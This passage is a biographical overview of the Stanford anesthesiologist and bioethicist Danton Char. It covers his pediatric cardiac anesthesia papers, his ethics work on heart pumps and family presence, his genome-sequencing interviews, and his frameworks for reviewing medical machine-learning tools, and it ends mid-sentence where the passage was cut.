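# Danton Char: From Pediatric Cardiac Anesthesia to the Ethics of Medical AI

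## Medical training, clinical work and posts at Stanford

Danton Char is a pediatric cardiac anesthesiologist and bioethicist at Stanford University and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital. He cares for infants and children with heart defects in the operating room. He also does research, some of it clinical and much of it about the ethical problems that arise when hospitals start using a new technology on patients. His Stanford Medicine biography lists genomic testing, artificial intelligence and mechanical circulatory support, which uses machines to do some or all of the work of a failing heart.

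Outside anesthesia, Char is known mostly for his work on AI. According to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Danton Char*, he co-wrote one of the first and most widely cited articles to anticipate ethical problems with AI tools in health care, and later one of the most widely cited frameworks for examining them. Stanford has reason to praise its own professor, but his 2018 article on the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine* was early. It dealt with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions or decisions without a programmer writing out every rule.

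Char works in empirical bioethics, which studies ethical questions by collecting data, often through interviews with the people affected. To study whether a doctor may switch off a child's heart pump, for example, an empirical bioethicist might interview doctors, nurses and parents who have faced that decision. Their answers can't settle whether the decision was right, but they can reveal problems that someone reasoning only from principles would not have thought of.

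### Training and academic rank

Char earned his medical degree from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in June 2005. He spent the next year, his first of supervised practice, as a surgical intern at Stanford, then returned to UCSF for a residency in anesthesiology that ended in August 2009. He followed it with two fellowships for subspecialty training, one at UCSF until August 2010 and one at Stanford until August 2011. The American Board of Anesthesiology certified him in anesthesia in 2010 and in pediatric anesthesia in 2013.

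These dates come from Stanford Children's Health's profile, *Danton Char, MD*. His profile at Stanford Health Care, the university's adult hospital system, lists the same years. His entry on Doximity, an online network for physicians, is titled *Danton Samuel Char MD* and lists the field of his UCSF fellowship as pediatric anesthesiology. It also lists his intern year as a general "transitional year", while the Stanford profiles list it as surgery. Stanford is more likely to be right because he was an intern there.

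Char has been a full professor of anesthesiology, perioperative and pain medicine at Stanford since April 1, 2026. Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2026) lists the promotion under the University Medical Line, the track for faculty who combine patient care with teaching and scholarship. His appointment is for a "continuing term", which has no end date but is not tenure. He was previously an associate professor, and some profiles still show that rank, including *Danton Char* from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Doximity's entry is even more out of date and lists him as an instructor.

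Char's other academic affiliation is with the medical school's bioethics center, which was called the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics for most of his time there. In May 2026 the university announced, in *Transformative gift advances biomedical ethics* (2026), that it had renamed the center for Laurie J. Girand, who made a large gift to it with her husband, Scott McGregor. Char held a professorial appointment there under the old name and still appears to be affiliated, since the Girand Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Publications* page lists three of his 2026 papers under the heading of a professor of pediatric anesthesiology.

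The center suited Char's interests. Its mission statement, in the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Who We Are*, lists empirical research first. David Magnus, who directed the center for 21 years, co-wrote at least eight papers with Char between 2015 and 2019, on subjects from drug shortages to machine learning. Char now also co-directs HEAL-AI, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence, with Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine whom KFF's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026) identifies as the lab's co-leader.

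### Anesthesia for children with heart defects

An anesthesiologist makes a patient unconscious, then takes over the patient's breathing and keeps blood pressure and oxygen within safe limits until the patient can manage alone. Many anesthetic drugs weaken the heartbeat or widen the blood vessels. A healthy child's body compensates for this, but a child with congenital heart disease, meaning a heart that formed abnormally before birth, may have very little ability to do so.

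In a 2012 case report, the earliest paper in Stanford Health Care's list of his publications, Char and three colleagues described a newborn with Goldenhar syndrome, a condition in which parts of the face, ears and spine develop abnormally. The baby's neck was severely curved and unstable. The aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, had a gap in it, and the wall between the heart's two pumping chambers had several holes.

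Each of these problems makes the others harder to treat. To place a breathing tube, an anesthesiologist normally tilts the head back and looks past the tongue with a lighted blade. In a baby with an unstable neck, that movement can injure the spinal cord, and an underdeveloped jaw can hide the windpipe anyway, so placing the tube may take longer. The circulation is also precarious. When the aorta has a gap, blood reaches the lower body through a fetal vessel that normally closes soon after birth, and how much gets there depends on the resistance in the lungs. Extra oxygen, the usual precaution before a difficult intubation, relaxes the lung vessels, which diverts blood from the kidneys and gut. The baby needs enough anesthetic not to struggle, but too much lowers the blood pressure. The paper's title refers to "airway and concurrent hemodynamic management", which is hard because the anesthesiologist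 has to manage the airway and the blood flow in the same few minutes.

A single case is a lesson for colleagues and can't show what works in general. Most of Char's other clinical papers ask narrower questions that a hospital can measure:

- B-type natriuretic peptide is a hormone that strained heart muscle releases. In 2014 he was part of a team that found an association between its level before surgery and how children fared after the Fontan operation, in which surgeons route blood from the veins straight to the lungs because the child has only one useful pumping chamber. He also led a pilot study of the same hormone in children whose pumping chambers had developed in each other's place.
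- Children with some heart defects live with low blood oxygen, the range in which clip-on oxygen sensors tend to be least reliable. A 2016 study that he co-wrote tested the accuracy of sensors sold for such children.
- A 2020 study found that numbing nerves in the chest wall reduced pain and opioid use after children received pacemakers or implanted defibrillators.

Char's more recent work includes a pilot study from early 2025, listed on Doximity, of how protamine affects blood pressure and flow during operations to rebuild the arteries of the lungs. Protamine reverses the blood thinner that patients need while on a heart-lung machine, and it can make blood pressure fall sharply. Pilot studies are small by design, so their results are better grounds for running a larger trial than for changing practice.

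Pediatric cardiac anesthesia can easily lead to an interest in ethics. The patient is unconscious and often too young to have a say even when awake, so parents and clinicians decide. Many of their decisions are irrevocable. Surgeons can't easily undo the rerouting of a child's circulation, and a donor heart given to one child can't go to another. The machines used in this work also raise ethical questions.

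### Heart pumps and the end of life

A ventricular assist device is a mechanical pump that moves blood from a weak heart to the rest of the body. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. *From the Editor* (2019), the introduction to an issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, traces the assist device to the surgeon Michael DeBakey's external pump and dates the first report of a newborn surviving on ECMO to 1976. It argues that these machines "completely changed the landscape of how we die".

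Char has worked with such machines as an anesthesiologist. A 2016 case report describes anesthesia for a child with failing lungs and extremely high pressure in the lung arteries. The team connected the child to an artificial lung outside the body, and the child later had a heart-lung transplant. Doctors hope for this outcome when they use the machine to support a patient until a donor organ is available.

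Adults who can't have a transplant may receive a heart pump as "destination therapy", meaning that they will live with it until they die. On average they live longer than similar patients on drugs alone, but some have serious infections, neurologic complications or pump malfunctions, and the relatives who care for them can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. In 2016 Char, Magnus and three colleagues published a study of clinicians' views on destination therapy for children. The decision is harder for children because they would have more years in which complications could accumulate, and would grow up attached to a machine that somebody else had chosen.

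*CPR and Ventricular Assist Devices* (2017), an editorial by Magnus and Char, introduces two articles in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. It retells the Greek myth of Eos, the goddess of the dawn, who begged Zeus to make her mortal lover Tithonus immortal but forgot to ask for lasting youth, so he withered and could not die. The editorial applies the myth to two "heroic cardiac interventions", the widespread use of cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the implanting of heart pumps. Either one can give the family the longer life it asked for without the health that everyone had assumed would come with it.

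A child whose pump runs until a donor heart arrives may do well. The comparison to Tithonus fits much better when a child has a major stroke during the wait. Nobody can tell on the day of surgery which will happen, so the decision to implant a pump is partly a decision about what to do if things go badly.

Much of Char's later work on pumps is about that second decision, and he often worked with Seth Hollander, a pediatric heart specialist. In 2021 Hollander, Char and colleagues reviewed 14 cases of "compassionate deactivation", in which clinicians turn off a child's pump so that the child can die. Fourteen cases can show how clinicians do this, but not how often it happens or how practice differs between hospitals. In 2022 Hollander, Char and their co-authors used a network database to study the end of life in children on pumps, and another paper that year reported the views of bereaved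 caregivers.

A standard but disputed position in medical ethics is that stopping a treatment is morally no different from never starting it. One practical argument for it is that if doctors thought they could not stop, they would hesitate to try, and some children who might have recovered would never get the treatment. But turning off a pump doesn't feel like declining to implant one. The child may be awake and talking that morning, and death can follow quickly. Char and two co-authors discussed the difference in a 2022 commentary, *Sharing Decisions When Withdrawing a Technology Is Not the Same as Withholding It*. Someone can accept that difference and still think that both choices are permissible. The difference does affect how the decision should be made, including who takes part and how long before the crisis the family first hears that the pump can be turned off.

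### Families in the room

Hospitals traditionally keep parents out of the room during invasive procedures. Clinicians' reasons range from habit to a belief that a parent will interfere, according to *The Impact of Parental Presence on Invasive Procedures*, a study from pediatric emergency medicine. Some worry that in front of a parent they could not speak freely about what might be wrong with the child or let a trainee do part of the work. But a parent's presence may calm both child and family and make the child easier to treat.

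In 2022, Char, fellow anesthesiologist Zoel Quiñónez and researcher Kimberly Pyke-Grimm published an article in *Anesthesia & Analgesia* on whether families could or should watch a relative's surgery, and when. The next year, Quiñónez, Char and a colleague reported a case in which a parent and child stayed in contact by video while the child went under anesthesia. The video call was a modest way around their separation at the operating-room door, which can be hard for both parent and child.

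In March 2025, the three of them and two co-authors published *Family Presence in Pediatric Cardiac Procedural Settings* in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics*. It is a qualitative study of clinicians, whom the subtitle calls "A Key Stakeholder Group". They are a sensible group to study because they control whether parents can be in the room, and a policy they distrust will not last long when they are busy. A study of this kind can show the range of reasons clinicians have and how they connect them, but not how common each reason is across hospitals or whether children do better with a parent there. Parents may also see the matter quite differently.

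In an earlier study, *Caregiver and provider attitudes toward family-centred rounding in paediatric acute care cardiology* (2023), Gal, Char and colleagues interviewed both clinicians and caregivers at one hospital about having families join the medical team's daily discussion of each patient. This is already the preferred practice in general pediatrics because researchers have linked it to fewer harmful errors and more satisfied families and staff, but much less was known about heart units. The team planned its recruitment to get a wide range of opinions, a sensible precaution when the sample is small and the most willing volunteers may be people who already like the idea.

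Other papers start from everyday frustrations at work. In 2015, Char and Magnus wrote about whether patients need to know when a drug shortage forces the anesthesiologist to use the next best option, and in 2020 Char and two colleagues published a study of how anesthesiologists deal with shortages. The same year, he contributed to a published case discussion about parents who demanded an epidural for a teenager who refused it, and co-wrote guidance in *Circulation* on which children with heart disease could wait when a crisis forces hospitals to postpone surgery.

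### The field and its funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, funds much of this kind of research in the United States. Since the early days of the Human Genome Project, it has had dedicated funding for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics and genomics. Stanford is one of the main centers for ELSI research. *Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics expands initiatives for ethics in genetics research* (The Stanford Daily, January 2025) reported that the bioethics center had received a five-year, $9.4 million grant from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, for ELSI work with Columbia University, the Hastings Center and Case Western Reserve University.

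The letter in an NIH grant's code roughly indicates what the money is for. K grants support a person's career. A K01 pays for a researcher's supervised training and first independent project, which for a physician mostly means time reserved for research, away from the operating room. R grants support a project, and the R01 is the standard large grant in that series. A supplement adds money to an existing grant, sometimes to fund an ethics study alongside a scientific one. Char's K01 supported his research on whole-genome sequencing, the reading of nearly all of a person's DNA, in critically ill children.

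## Research on genome sequencing in critically ill children

When Char applied for the K01, he was a trained cardiac anesthesiologist with some clinical research experience, but he still needed training in interview methods, genetics and bioethics. According to his application on Grantome, a database of research grants, his goal was to "reposition himself as a ELSI researcher for this fragile patient population". The National Human Genome Research Institute funded the award (HG008498) from September 18, 2015, to June 30, 2020. He had already written about the subject a few months before the award began, in *Whole-genome sequencing in critically ill infants and emerging ethical challenges* (2015), a three-page article in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine*.

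Char's primary mentor was Mildred Cho, who led Stanford's Center for Integration of Research on Genetics and Ethics, and David Magnus was his co-mentor. His advisors were Sandra Lee, an anthropologist who studied how genomics was entering medicine, and Euan Ashley, who directed Stanford's Center for Inherited Cardiovascular Disease and worked on interpreting whole genomes to diagnose heart conditions. Ashley's expertise was useful because an ethicist who misunderstands what a sequencing result can establish will probably misjudge what doctors may do with it.

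"We have virtually no knowledge about how clinical genomics will affect critical care," the application states. Char proposed first to ask clinicians how they expected sequencing to affect the care of critically ill children with congenital heart disease. He would then find out how parents' views of the test depended on what doctors might use it for. Finally, he would observe a pilot in which clinicians tried sequencing on such children, and record ethical problems as they arose. The pilot was an important part of the plan because interviews reveal what people expect and fear, but what they do under pressure can be different.

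Grantome's record from the grant's fourth year lists four papers, and none of their titles refers to the pilot. One of the papers is the 2018 article on machine learning, so the genetics grant supported Char's early work on AI.

### From a DNA result to a decision at the bedside

To sequence a child's genome, laboratory staff usually extract DNA from a blood sample. A machine reads the DNA in fragments, and software compares them with a reference human genome to find about five million variants, or places where the child's DNA differs. Software ranks the variants by how likely each one is to cause disease and matches them against the child's symptoms. Specialists then judge the leading candidates. They may classify a variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, or a "variant of uncertain significance", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is harmful.

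A specialist laboratory can now sequence a child's genome in about a day and a half, so the results can arrive while the child is still in intensive care. Suppose a newborn is on a ventilator and surgeons are deciding whether to repair a severe heart defect. The laboratory reports a variant that doctors have seen in only a few other children, some of whom died early or had severe developmental delays.

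The team first has to decide whether the variant caused the baby's illness or is a coincidence. Even if it is the cause, the baby may not have the same outcome as the other children. *The Future of Newborn Genomic Screening* (2023) points out that the same variant can affect people very differently, including identical twins. The published cases may also be unusually severe, because doctors are more likely to sequence the sickest children.

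But the baby can't wait for better data. If the team operates, it may put a dying child through weeks of painful treatment. If it moves to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering and not to prolong life, the baby will probably die and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. The death may even make the variant look more lethal to the next team. Char and his co-authors also warned about this kind of self-fulfilling prediction in the machine-learning article. The team usually also considers scans, blood tests and the family's wishes, so it is hard to tell afterward how much the genetic result affected the decision.

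### What clinicians and parents said

In 2018 Char, Lee, Magnus and their colleagues published the clinician interviews in *Genetics in Medicine*. They had spoken with 34 clinicians who cared for critically ill children with congenital heart disease at one busy pediatric heart center. The interviews, held in person or by telephone, were semistructured: the interviewer had a set of questions but could follow up on the answers. The researchers looked for themes in the transcripts.

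The clinicians had doubts about whether sequencing was accurate and well enough validated, but they were using it anyway. They reported using results to justify declaring further treatment futile and withdrawing or rationing care, and they expected to do more of this. They also discussed selective termination of pregnancies. The researchers found that clinicians were experiencing moral distress because they had to make high-stakes decisions with results they only partly understood. The researchers recommended giving clinicians decision support and telling families about the risk that results could be used to ration or withdraw care.

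This is probably the most important finding in Char's genomics research, because the study found that doctors don't always ignore results they distrust. It included only 34 people at one center, so it can't show how common the practice was. The participants were also describing their own decisions, and their accounts may differ from the medical records.

A related set of interviews suggests that staffing was part of the problem. Clinicians who treated the same kind of patient felt pressure to act on genetic results without enough training to assess them. They wanted prompt help from genetic counselors and other specialists who understood critical care. If a shortage of these specialists was the main cause of the distress, hiring more of them is the best remedy, and there is less reason to hold back the test.

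For the second aim, Gal, Deuitch and colleagues, with Char as senior author, interviewed 35 families at a high-volume pediatric heart center (*Parental attitudes toward clinical genomic sequencing in children with critical cardiac disease*, 2021). Families took some comfort in knowing the likely course of their child's disease, but were much less comfortable taking part in decisions when they knew little about sequencing. They also feared that hospitals would use the results to ration care and that third parties would use them in ways that added to the family's financial strain.

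The researchers concluded that these fears appeared to strain families' trust in the health system as a whole. Frightened parents may also refuse both the test and the research, yet doctors can learn what a variant means only by following many children who have it. An earlier conference abstract, *Family attitudes toward genomic sequencing in children with cardiac disease* (2020), lists privacy, insurance and genetic discrimination among its keywords.

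Other parents have reacted more positively. Relias Media's *Surprisingly Positive Parental Views on Genomic Testing for Seriously Ill Children* describes research on parents of children with cancer, many of whom felt relieved of guilt or worry after receiving the results. Some had feared that they had passed on a cancer gene or caused the disease by something they did. The two findings are compatible because the cancer parents were describing how they felt about having the information, while the heart families' worst fears were about what other people would do with it.

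### Genetic reasons to refuse a transplant

Hospitals could use genetic findings to ration care, for example by keeping a child off the waiting list for a donor heart. In *Genomic Contraindications for Heart Transplantation*, published in *Pediatrics*, Char, Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues (2017) presented a case in which genomic findings seemed to play a role in whether a boy would be listed, and asked experts in bioethics and cardiology to discuss it. The article distinguishes analytic uncertainty about how most variants affect the body from moral uncertainty about how much even a well-understood result should influence the decision.

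The argument for refusal is that donor hearts are scarce. If a variant means that the child will soon die of something a new heart can't fix, another child may gain many more years from the organ. Transplant programs already consider a candidate's other illnesses when they decide whom to list, and on this view the DNA result is just another piece of medical evidence.

A variant is often much weaker evidence than a visibly failing organ. Using it to exclude children can also be arbitrary, because a child who has the same variant but hasn't been tested stays on the list. The scarcity argument is much weaker if the variant predicts intellectual disability rather than early death, since the heart may last just as long. Refusing a child a transplant because of a disability, when the transplant would probably help, may also be illegal discrimination in the United States.

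Michael Deem, a 2017 co-author now at the University of Pittsburgh, discussed this problem in a later seminar. The abstract describes two early cases in which programs decided against listing a child after sequencing. In both, the test confirmed a provisional diagnosis but also revealed variants associated with cognitive disability and psychiatric illness. Deem asks whether programs can use sequencing justly in these decisions without further entrenching bias against patients with disabilities.

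Few pediatric transplant programs seem to refuse patients outright on genetic grounds. A survey was sent to 163 U.S. programs that transplant livers, hearts or kidneys into children, and 42% responded. Of those, 6%, or about four programs, had declined to list patients because of secondary genetic findings or a family history of a genetic condition. But 16% had required genetic testing without a specific medical reason, which suggests that some may use it to screen candidates. In one hypothetical scenario, 61% treated a genetic risk of future disease as a reason against listing, though not an absolute bar.

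Carvajal, Gooch and colleagues (2022) found that children with genetic disorders had promising midterm outcomes after heart transplants, even though they had more health problems beforehand (*Midterm Outcomes of Heart Transplantation in Children with Genetic Disorders*). Transplant programs had selected all of these children, so the result can't show how the children who were refused would have fared. It is still a good reason not to treat a genetic disorder as an automatic bar to transplant.

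### The case for sequencing early

Hospitals still have reason to use the test. *The NSIGHT1-randomized controlled trial* (Petrikin, Cakici and colleagues, 2018) compared rapid sequencing with standard testing in intensive-care infants under four months old whose doctors suspected a genetic disease. Within 28 days, 31% of the sequenced group had a diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. The researchers ended the trial early because of a loss of equipoise, meaning people no longer saw the two options as equally promising.

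A larger trial, NICUSeq, randomly assigned 354 acutely ill infants to receive sequencing results within either 15 or 60 days. CHOC's *Randomized trial demonstrates whole-genome sequencing leads to precision care*, a news release from a participating hospital, reports that access to sequencing doubled both the share of infants with a precise diagnosis and the share whose care changed. Scientists from Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, took part, which is a reason to look closely at the details, but the result fits the rest of the literature. Across 44 studies of severely ill children, 37% of those tested received a genetic diagnosis and 26% had a change in care.

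A diagnosis can help. A healthy 16-year-old was treated at a San Diego hospital after a cardiac arrest at home that heart tests didn't explain. Sequencing found a variant associated with a dangerous rhythm disorder, and her doctors switched her to drugs suited to that disorder. She was one of 38 children sequenced in the hospital's intensive care unit, 17 of whom got a diagnosis. For four of the 17, the changes in care that followed included palliative care. The laboratory did not report variants of uncertain significance, which is a simple way to stop doctors from reading too much into them.

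Other hospitals do report such variants. *Multi-center implementation of rapid whole genome sequencing* (2024) covered 188 infants at eight hospitals. Of these infants, 35% received a diagnosis, in a median of six days. Clinicians reported a major change in care for 70% of the diagnosed infants and 23% of those with an uncertain variant. Some of the changes in the uncertain group may have been sensible, such as a referral to a specialist, but 23% is high enough to take Char's concern about uncertain results seriously.

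"Changed care" is a poor measure of benefit. *The Future of Newborn Genomic Screening* discusses a Dutch hospital that admitted 1,254 infants to intensive care over two years and considered 24 suitable for sequencing. Seven had a finding that seemed to explain their symptoms. For five, the change was a move to comfort care, and none of the seven received a beneficial new treatment because of the test. The article makes a similar point about Project Baby Bear, a California program whose analysts found that sequencing saved money. Much of the saving came from 11 cases in which clinicians withdrew life support after the results came back.

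Comfort care can be the right outcome, since an accurate early diagnosis of a fatal disease may spare a child a great deal of suffering. But *The Future of Newborn Genomic Screening* also cites a study in which a diagnosis of Noonan syndrome led to palliative care, although children with that syndrome often have a good quality of life. Other facts about that child may have justified the decision, but outsiders can't check because published studies rarely explain how much weight the genetic result had.

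Supporters of sequencing have grown impatient with concerns about it. Franck, Dimmock and colleagues (2021) call for "shifting from unease to evidence, education, and equitable implementation" in the subtitle of their one-page letter to the *Journal of Pediatrics*, *Rapid whole-genome sequencing in critically ill children*. David Dimmock and Stephen Kingsmore, two of the letter's four authors, had also worked on NSIGHT1.

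There are good reasons for that shift. Without sequencing, doctors still have to make decisions about surgery and life support, but with less information. Roughly 200,000 American children a year would probably benefit from rapid sequencing, and fewer than 5% of them get it, partly because insurers don't cover it. But the trials measured diagnoses and changes in care, not whether decisions to refuse a transplant or withdraw treatment were correct, and Char's interviews were about those decisions. The evidence supports testing many more children with unexplained illness, but not denying or withdrawing treatment because of a variant that doctors don't understand.

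### Sequencing in 2025 and 2026

Rapid sequencing is now routine at some hospitals. Palmquist, Solorzano and colleagues (2026), in *Provider Perceptions of the Impact of Rapid Whole Genome Sequencing on Care and Management*, describe it as "emerging as the standard-of-care" for critically ill newborns and children. In their survey at a Salt Lake City children's hospital, they asked the responsible clinician about each patient after the results came back. Asking about specific patients should reveal more than asking about sequencing in general, though clinicians who ordered a test may be inclined to think it helped.

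Attitudes have also become more favorable, at least where hospitals have organized the work well. A 2025 review, *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children with Suspected, Undiagnosed Genetic Diseases*, describes interviews with staff at the five Project Baby Bear hospitals. Like Char's interviewees, they worried about complex results, insurance and possible harm to families, but all were optimistic about the test. Each hospital had a "project champion" who secured institutional support and managed the project, so staff there were more likely to be optimistic than staff at most hospitals.

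The uncertainty remains, and some specialists now plan for it. *Managing the Uncertainty of "Precision" While Navigating Goals of Care* (2025) notes that the professional college for genetics specialists strongly recommends considering sequencing for newborns with congenital anomalies, and that results may affect urgent decisions about life support. It follows the discussion about a child with a neuromuscular condition, whose family is considering a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the neck) for long-term ventilation, under three possible genetic results. It recommends that newborn specialists, geneticists and palliative care doctors interpret the results together, which is close to the support Char and his colleagues asked for in 2018.

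*Evaluation of Exome and Genome Sequencing for Critically Ill Pediatric Cardiac Patients* (2025) reports that testing recommendations exist for heart-muscle disease, inherited rhythm disorders and high pressure in the lung arteries, but not for broad use of sequencing across cardiac intensive care. A baby with a structural heart defect, the kind of patient Char's grant was about, may therefore get sequencing at one hospital but not at another.

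## How Char and his colleagues look for ethical problems in medical AI

In his genomics interviews, Char found that doctors were acting on test results they only partly understood. Prediction software could put doctors in the same position with far more patients. In March 2018, while the K01 award was still supporting his genetics research, Char wrote a three-page article, *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, with Magnus and Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who builds prediction tools from hospital records. They warned that private companies were "rushing to build machine learning into medical decision making" before anyone had thought through the ethics.

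### The warning in 2018

The article appeared more than four years before ChatGPT and is mainly about software that learns from patient records and advises doctors. Its most familiar argument is about biased data. Programs that predicted which offenders would commit another crime had already shown racial bias. When researchers used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of a mostly white Massachusetts town, to estimate heart risk in people who weren't white, the estimates were too high for some groups and too low for others. Char and his co-authors expected the same problem with genetic predictions for populations that geneticists had rarely studied. They also thought machine learning could reduce disparities if its designers corrected for biases they knew about.

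Biased data can mislead well-meaning designers, and other designers may act in bad faith. Uber had built a tool called Greyball to identify riders who might be undercover officials, and Volkswagen had programmed cars to cut their emissions during tests. A company that sells software to hospitals could similarly steer doctors toward drugs or devices in which it has a stake, and the doctors might never notice. It could also steer them toward whatever raises the hospital's quality scores, which affect the hospital's reputation and income, even if patients are no better off. The Uber and Volkswagen cases are evidence that companies will design software unethically, but not that hospital software was already designed that way.

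Char and his colleagues also worried that doctors would trust software too much, even when it was built honestly. Clinicians increasingly work in shifts, so fewer of them follow an illness from its first symptoms to its outcome. Knowledge of how a disease progresses therefore comes more from published research and electronic records, and less from any one doctor's experience. They feared that this electronic memory would acquire "an authority that was perhaps never intended". A disputed diagnosis can look settled once a programmer has built it into an algorithm.

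Their last argument was about doctors' duties to patients. A doctor who wants to keep something truly confidential has to leave it out of the electronic record, but software can't help a patient whose information is missing. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, but if a hospital, a software company and a doctor all shape a decision, it is unclear which of them has that duty. Char and colleagues wanted machine-learning systems held to the ethical standards that bind people in health care, but left open whether laws, programming or expert committees should do this.

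### When a prediction makes itself come true

The article's most useful warning is that if clinicians always withdraw care after a certain finding, software may classify that finding as always fatal.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital admits 100 patients with the same severe brain injury, and 20 of them would survive with full treatment. The doctors believe that nobody survives this injury, so they withdraw treatment and all 100 die. A program that learns from these records will give the next patient a 100% risk of death, even though the risk with full treatment is 80%.

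The hospital then tests the program on its next 100 patients. The doctors see the prediction and withdraw treatment, all the patients die, and the program appears perfectly accurate. More data of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident in it.

Treating a few patients barely changes the recorded death rate. If the doctors had fully treated 10 of the first 100 patients, chosen at random, about two would have lived, and the records would show a death rate of 98% even though 20% of patients survive with full treatment. An analyst could look only at the treated patients, but doctors tend to treat those who look strongest, which makes the injury look less deadly than it is.

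Char and his colleagues connected this problem to the use of genetic findings in transplant decisions. A program trained on those decisions could learn to repeat them and present the result as a medical fact.

### A framework that follows the tool

In *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (2020), Char, Michael Abràmoff and Chris Feudtner tried to go beyond listing dangers and set out what a hospital should check, and when. Abràmoff is an eye specialist at the University of Iowa, and Feudtner is a pediatrician and ethicist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The three thought that people had been finding ethical problems in a "reactive, ad hoc, and fragmented" way, usually after something had gone wrong.

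Their framework follows a tool from the first idea to daily use. Beside each stage of building it, they set the evaluation that should happen at that point and the ethical questions that the evaluation raises. The main stages are roughly these:

| Stage | What evaluators examine | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The tool's purpose and its makers' interests | Who gains if doctors follow its advice? |
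| Development | The data that the tool learns from | Do the records contain past discrimination, and who owns them? |
| Calibration | Accuracy, and the balance between kinds of error | Is it worse to miss a sick patient or to alarm a healthy one? |
| Implementation and oversight | Accuracy and use in ordinary care | Is anyone using the tool for a purpose that nobody tested? |

At conception, the makers should disclose whether the tool only advises a clinician or acts without one, since that affects who is responsible for a mistake. They should also disclose whether it is "locked" or keeps learning from new patients. A tool that keeps learning is harder to evaluate because it may have changed since it was tested. Even a locked tool needs repeated checks, because patients and treatments change and old patterns in the data stop holding.

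Calibration involves a choice about whom to harm. In another invented example, a tool screens 1,000 people with diabetes for an eye disease that 100 of them have. At a sensitive setting, it finds 95 of those cases but also flags 180 healthy people. At a stricter setting, it finds 80 and flags only 45 healthy people. The sensitive setting therefore catches 15 more cases and sends 135 more healthy people to a specialist, or nine for each extra case. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed case is, how long the wait for a specialist is and who pays for the visit. The programmer who picks the setting decides these questions for everyone, perhaps without noticing.

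Medical AI may do well in testing but not in later use. Software that helps doctors read mammograms and heart tracings looked useful in early studies, but later evaluations in ordinary practice found no benefit and some possible harm. Char and colleagues also warned that people would put tools to new uses. One of their examples was a hospital trying to keep its mortality statistics low by using a program that predicts death.

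Char and his colleagues resisted the idea that machine learning needs its own ethics. Most medical AI does ordinary medical tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or estimating a patient's prognosis, and ethicists have studied those tasks for decades. Reviewers who recognize a familiar problem can therefore start from earlier answers to it.

Abràmoff had a commercial interest in the subject. He founded and ran Digital Diagnostics, which sells AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician. The article discloses his patents and ownership, and it opens with the Food and Drug Administration's authorization of one such system, which he had developed. Char also wrote *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* with Abràmoff and Danny Tobey. It describes an arrangement in which the creator of the AI accepts medical liability for its decisions.

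His experience was useful, since few ethicists have taken a medical AI system through federal review. But the passages that suit a company like his call for more caution. One is the argument that people are biased because they judge a machine's mistake more harshly than an equally likely and equally harmful human mistake. The argument is reasonable, but a seller of autonomous AI would also like hospitals to believe it. Other parts of the framework, including disclosure and continued checks after sale, would cost such a company money.

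### What the critics said

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the article with a set of short responses. Some critics doubted that the article's approach was new. In *An Ethical Framework to Nowhere*, Swirsky, Gu and Boyd pointed out that "value sensitive design", a way of considering human values while building technology, was already more than 20 years old. They also thought that a straight line of stages would soon be out of date, and wanted ethicists to work in quick cycles with designers and users. The first complaint is fair. The second is partly fair, because the article doesn't explain how programmers would learn about a problem found at the bedside, though it does tell users to look back at earlier decisions and ahead to later ones.

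Other critics thought it covered the wrong things. In *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020) objected that it gave too much space to technical design. They wrote that nobody disputes that a tool should be accurate at a reasonable cost, so accuracy is more an engineering challenge than an ethical one. That is true of accuracy in general but not of calibration, where reducing one kind of error usually increases another and somebody has to choose between them. Anna Lewis made the related point in her own commentary that machine learning is exceptional in at least one way, because its developers have to write their moral choices in a formal code. They have to put a number on the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, which a doctor can leave vague.

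Skorburg (2020), in *What Counts as "Clinical Data" in Machine Learning Healthcare Applications?*, questioned the claim that medical AI mostly uses standard clinical information. Developers were already looking for signs of depression in social media posts, phone-scrolling patterns and fitness trackers. Privacy rules written for medical records may not cover such data, and others want it too. Skorburg cites reporting from Australia that advertisers could tell in real time when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". The 2020 framework mentions data from outside the clinic but says little about it, so the framework is a better guide to a hospital's own tools than to a wellness app.

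McLennan, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *AI Ethics Is Not a Panacea*, made the broadest criticism. They described a commercial program, used on millions of patients, that predicted who needed extra care. Its designers left race out to avoid bias and used past spending as a measure of need. But Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the program badly underestimated how sick they were. The commentators called the framework "a solid step forward" but argued that algorithms will keep reproducing health disparities until society deals with the causes. That limits what any review of a single tool can achieve, but a reviewer could have caught this particular error by asking whether spending was a fair measure of need.

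A more practical worry was that nobody would use the framework. The editorial *Planning for the Known Unknown* welcomed it as a first step but noted that its call for explainable software is hard to meet when a program's inner workings are invisible. *Embedded ethics could help implement the pipeline model framework for machine learning* proposed putting ethicists inside development teams, where they could raise a problem while it was still easy to fix.

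Char, Abramoff and Feudtner replied to their critics in *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, subtitled "Valuable, Even Necessary, but Never Comprehensive". They noted that a failure to anticipate ethical problems had already set back other promising treatments, such as stem-cell therapies. They had conceded much of the critics' case in the original article, where they called the framework "undoubtedly incomplete" and admitted that it neither assigned responsibility nor settled the trade-offs it uncovered. Those admissions answer the
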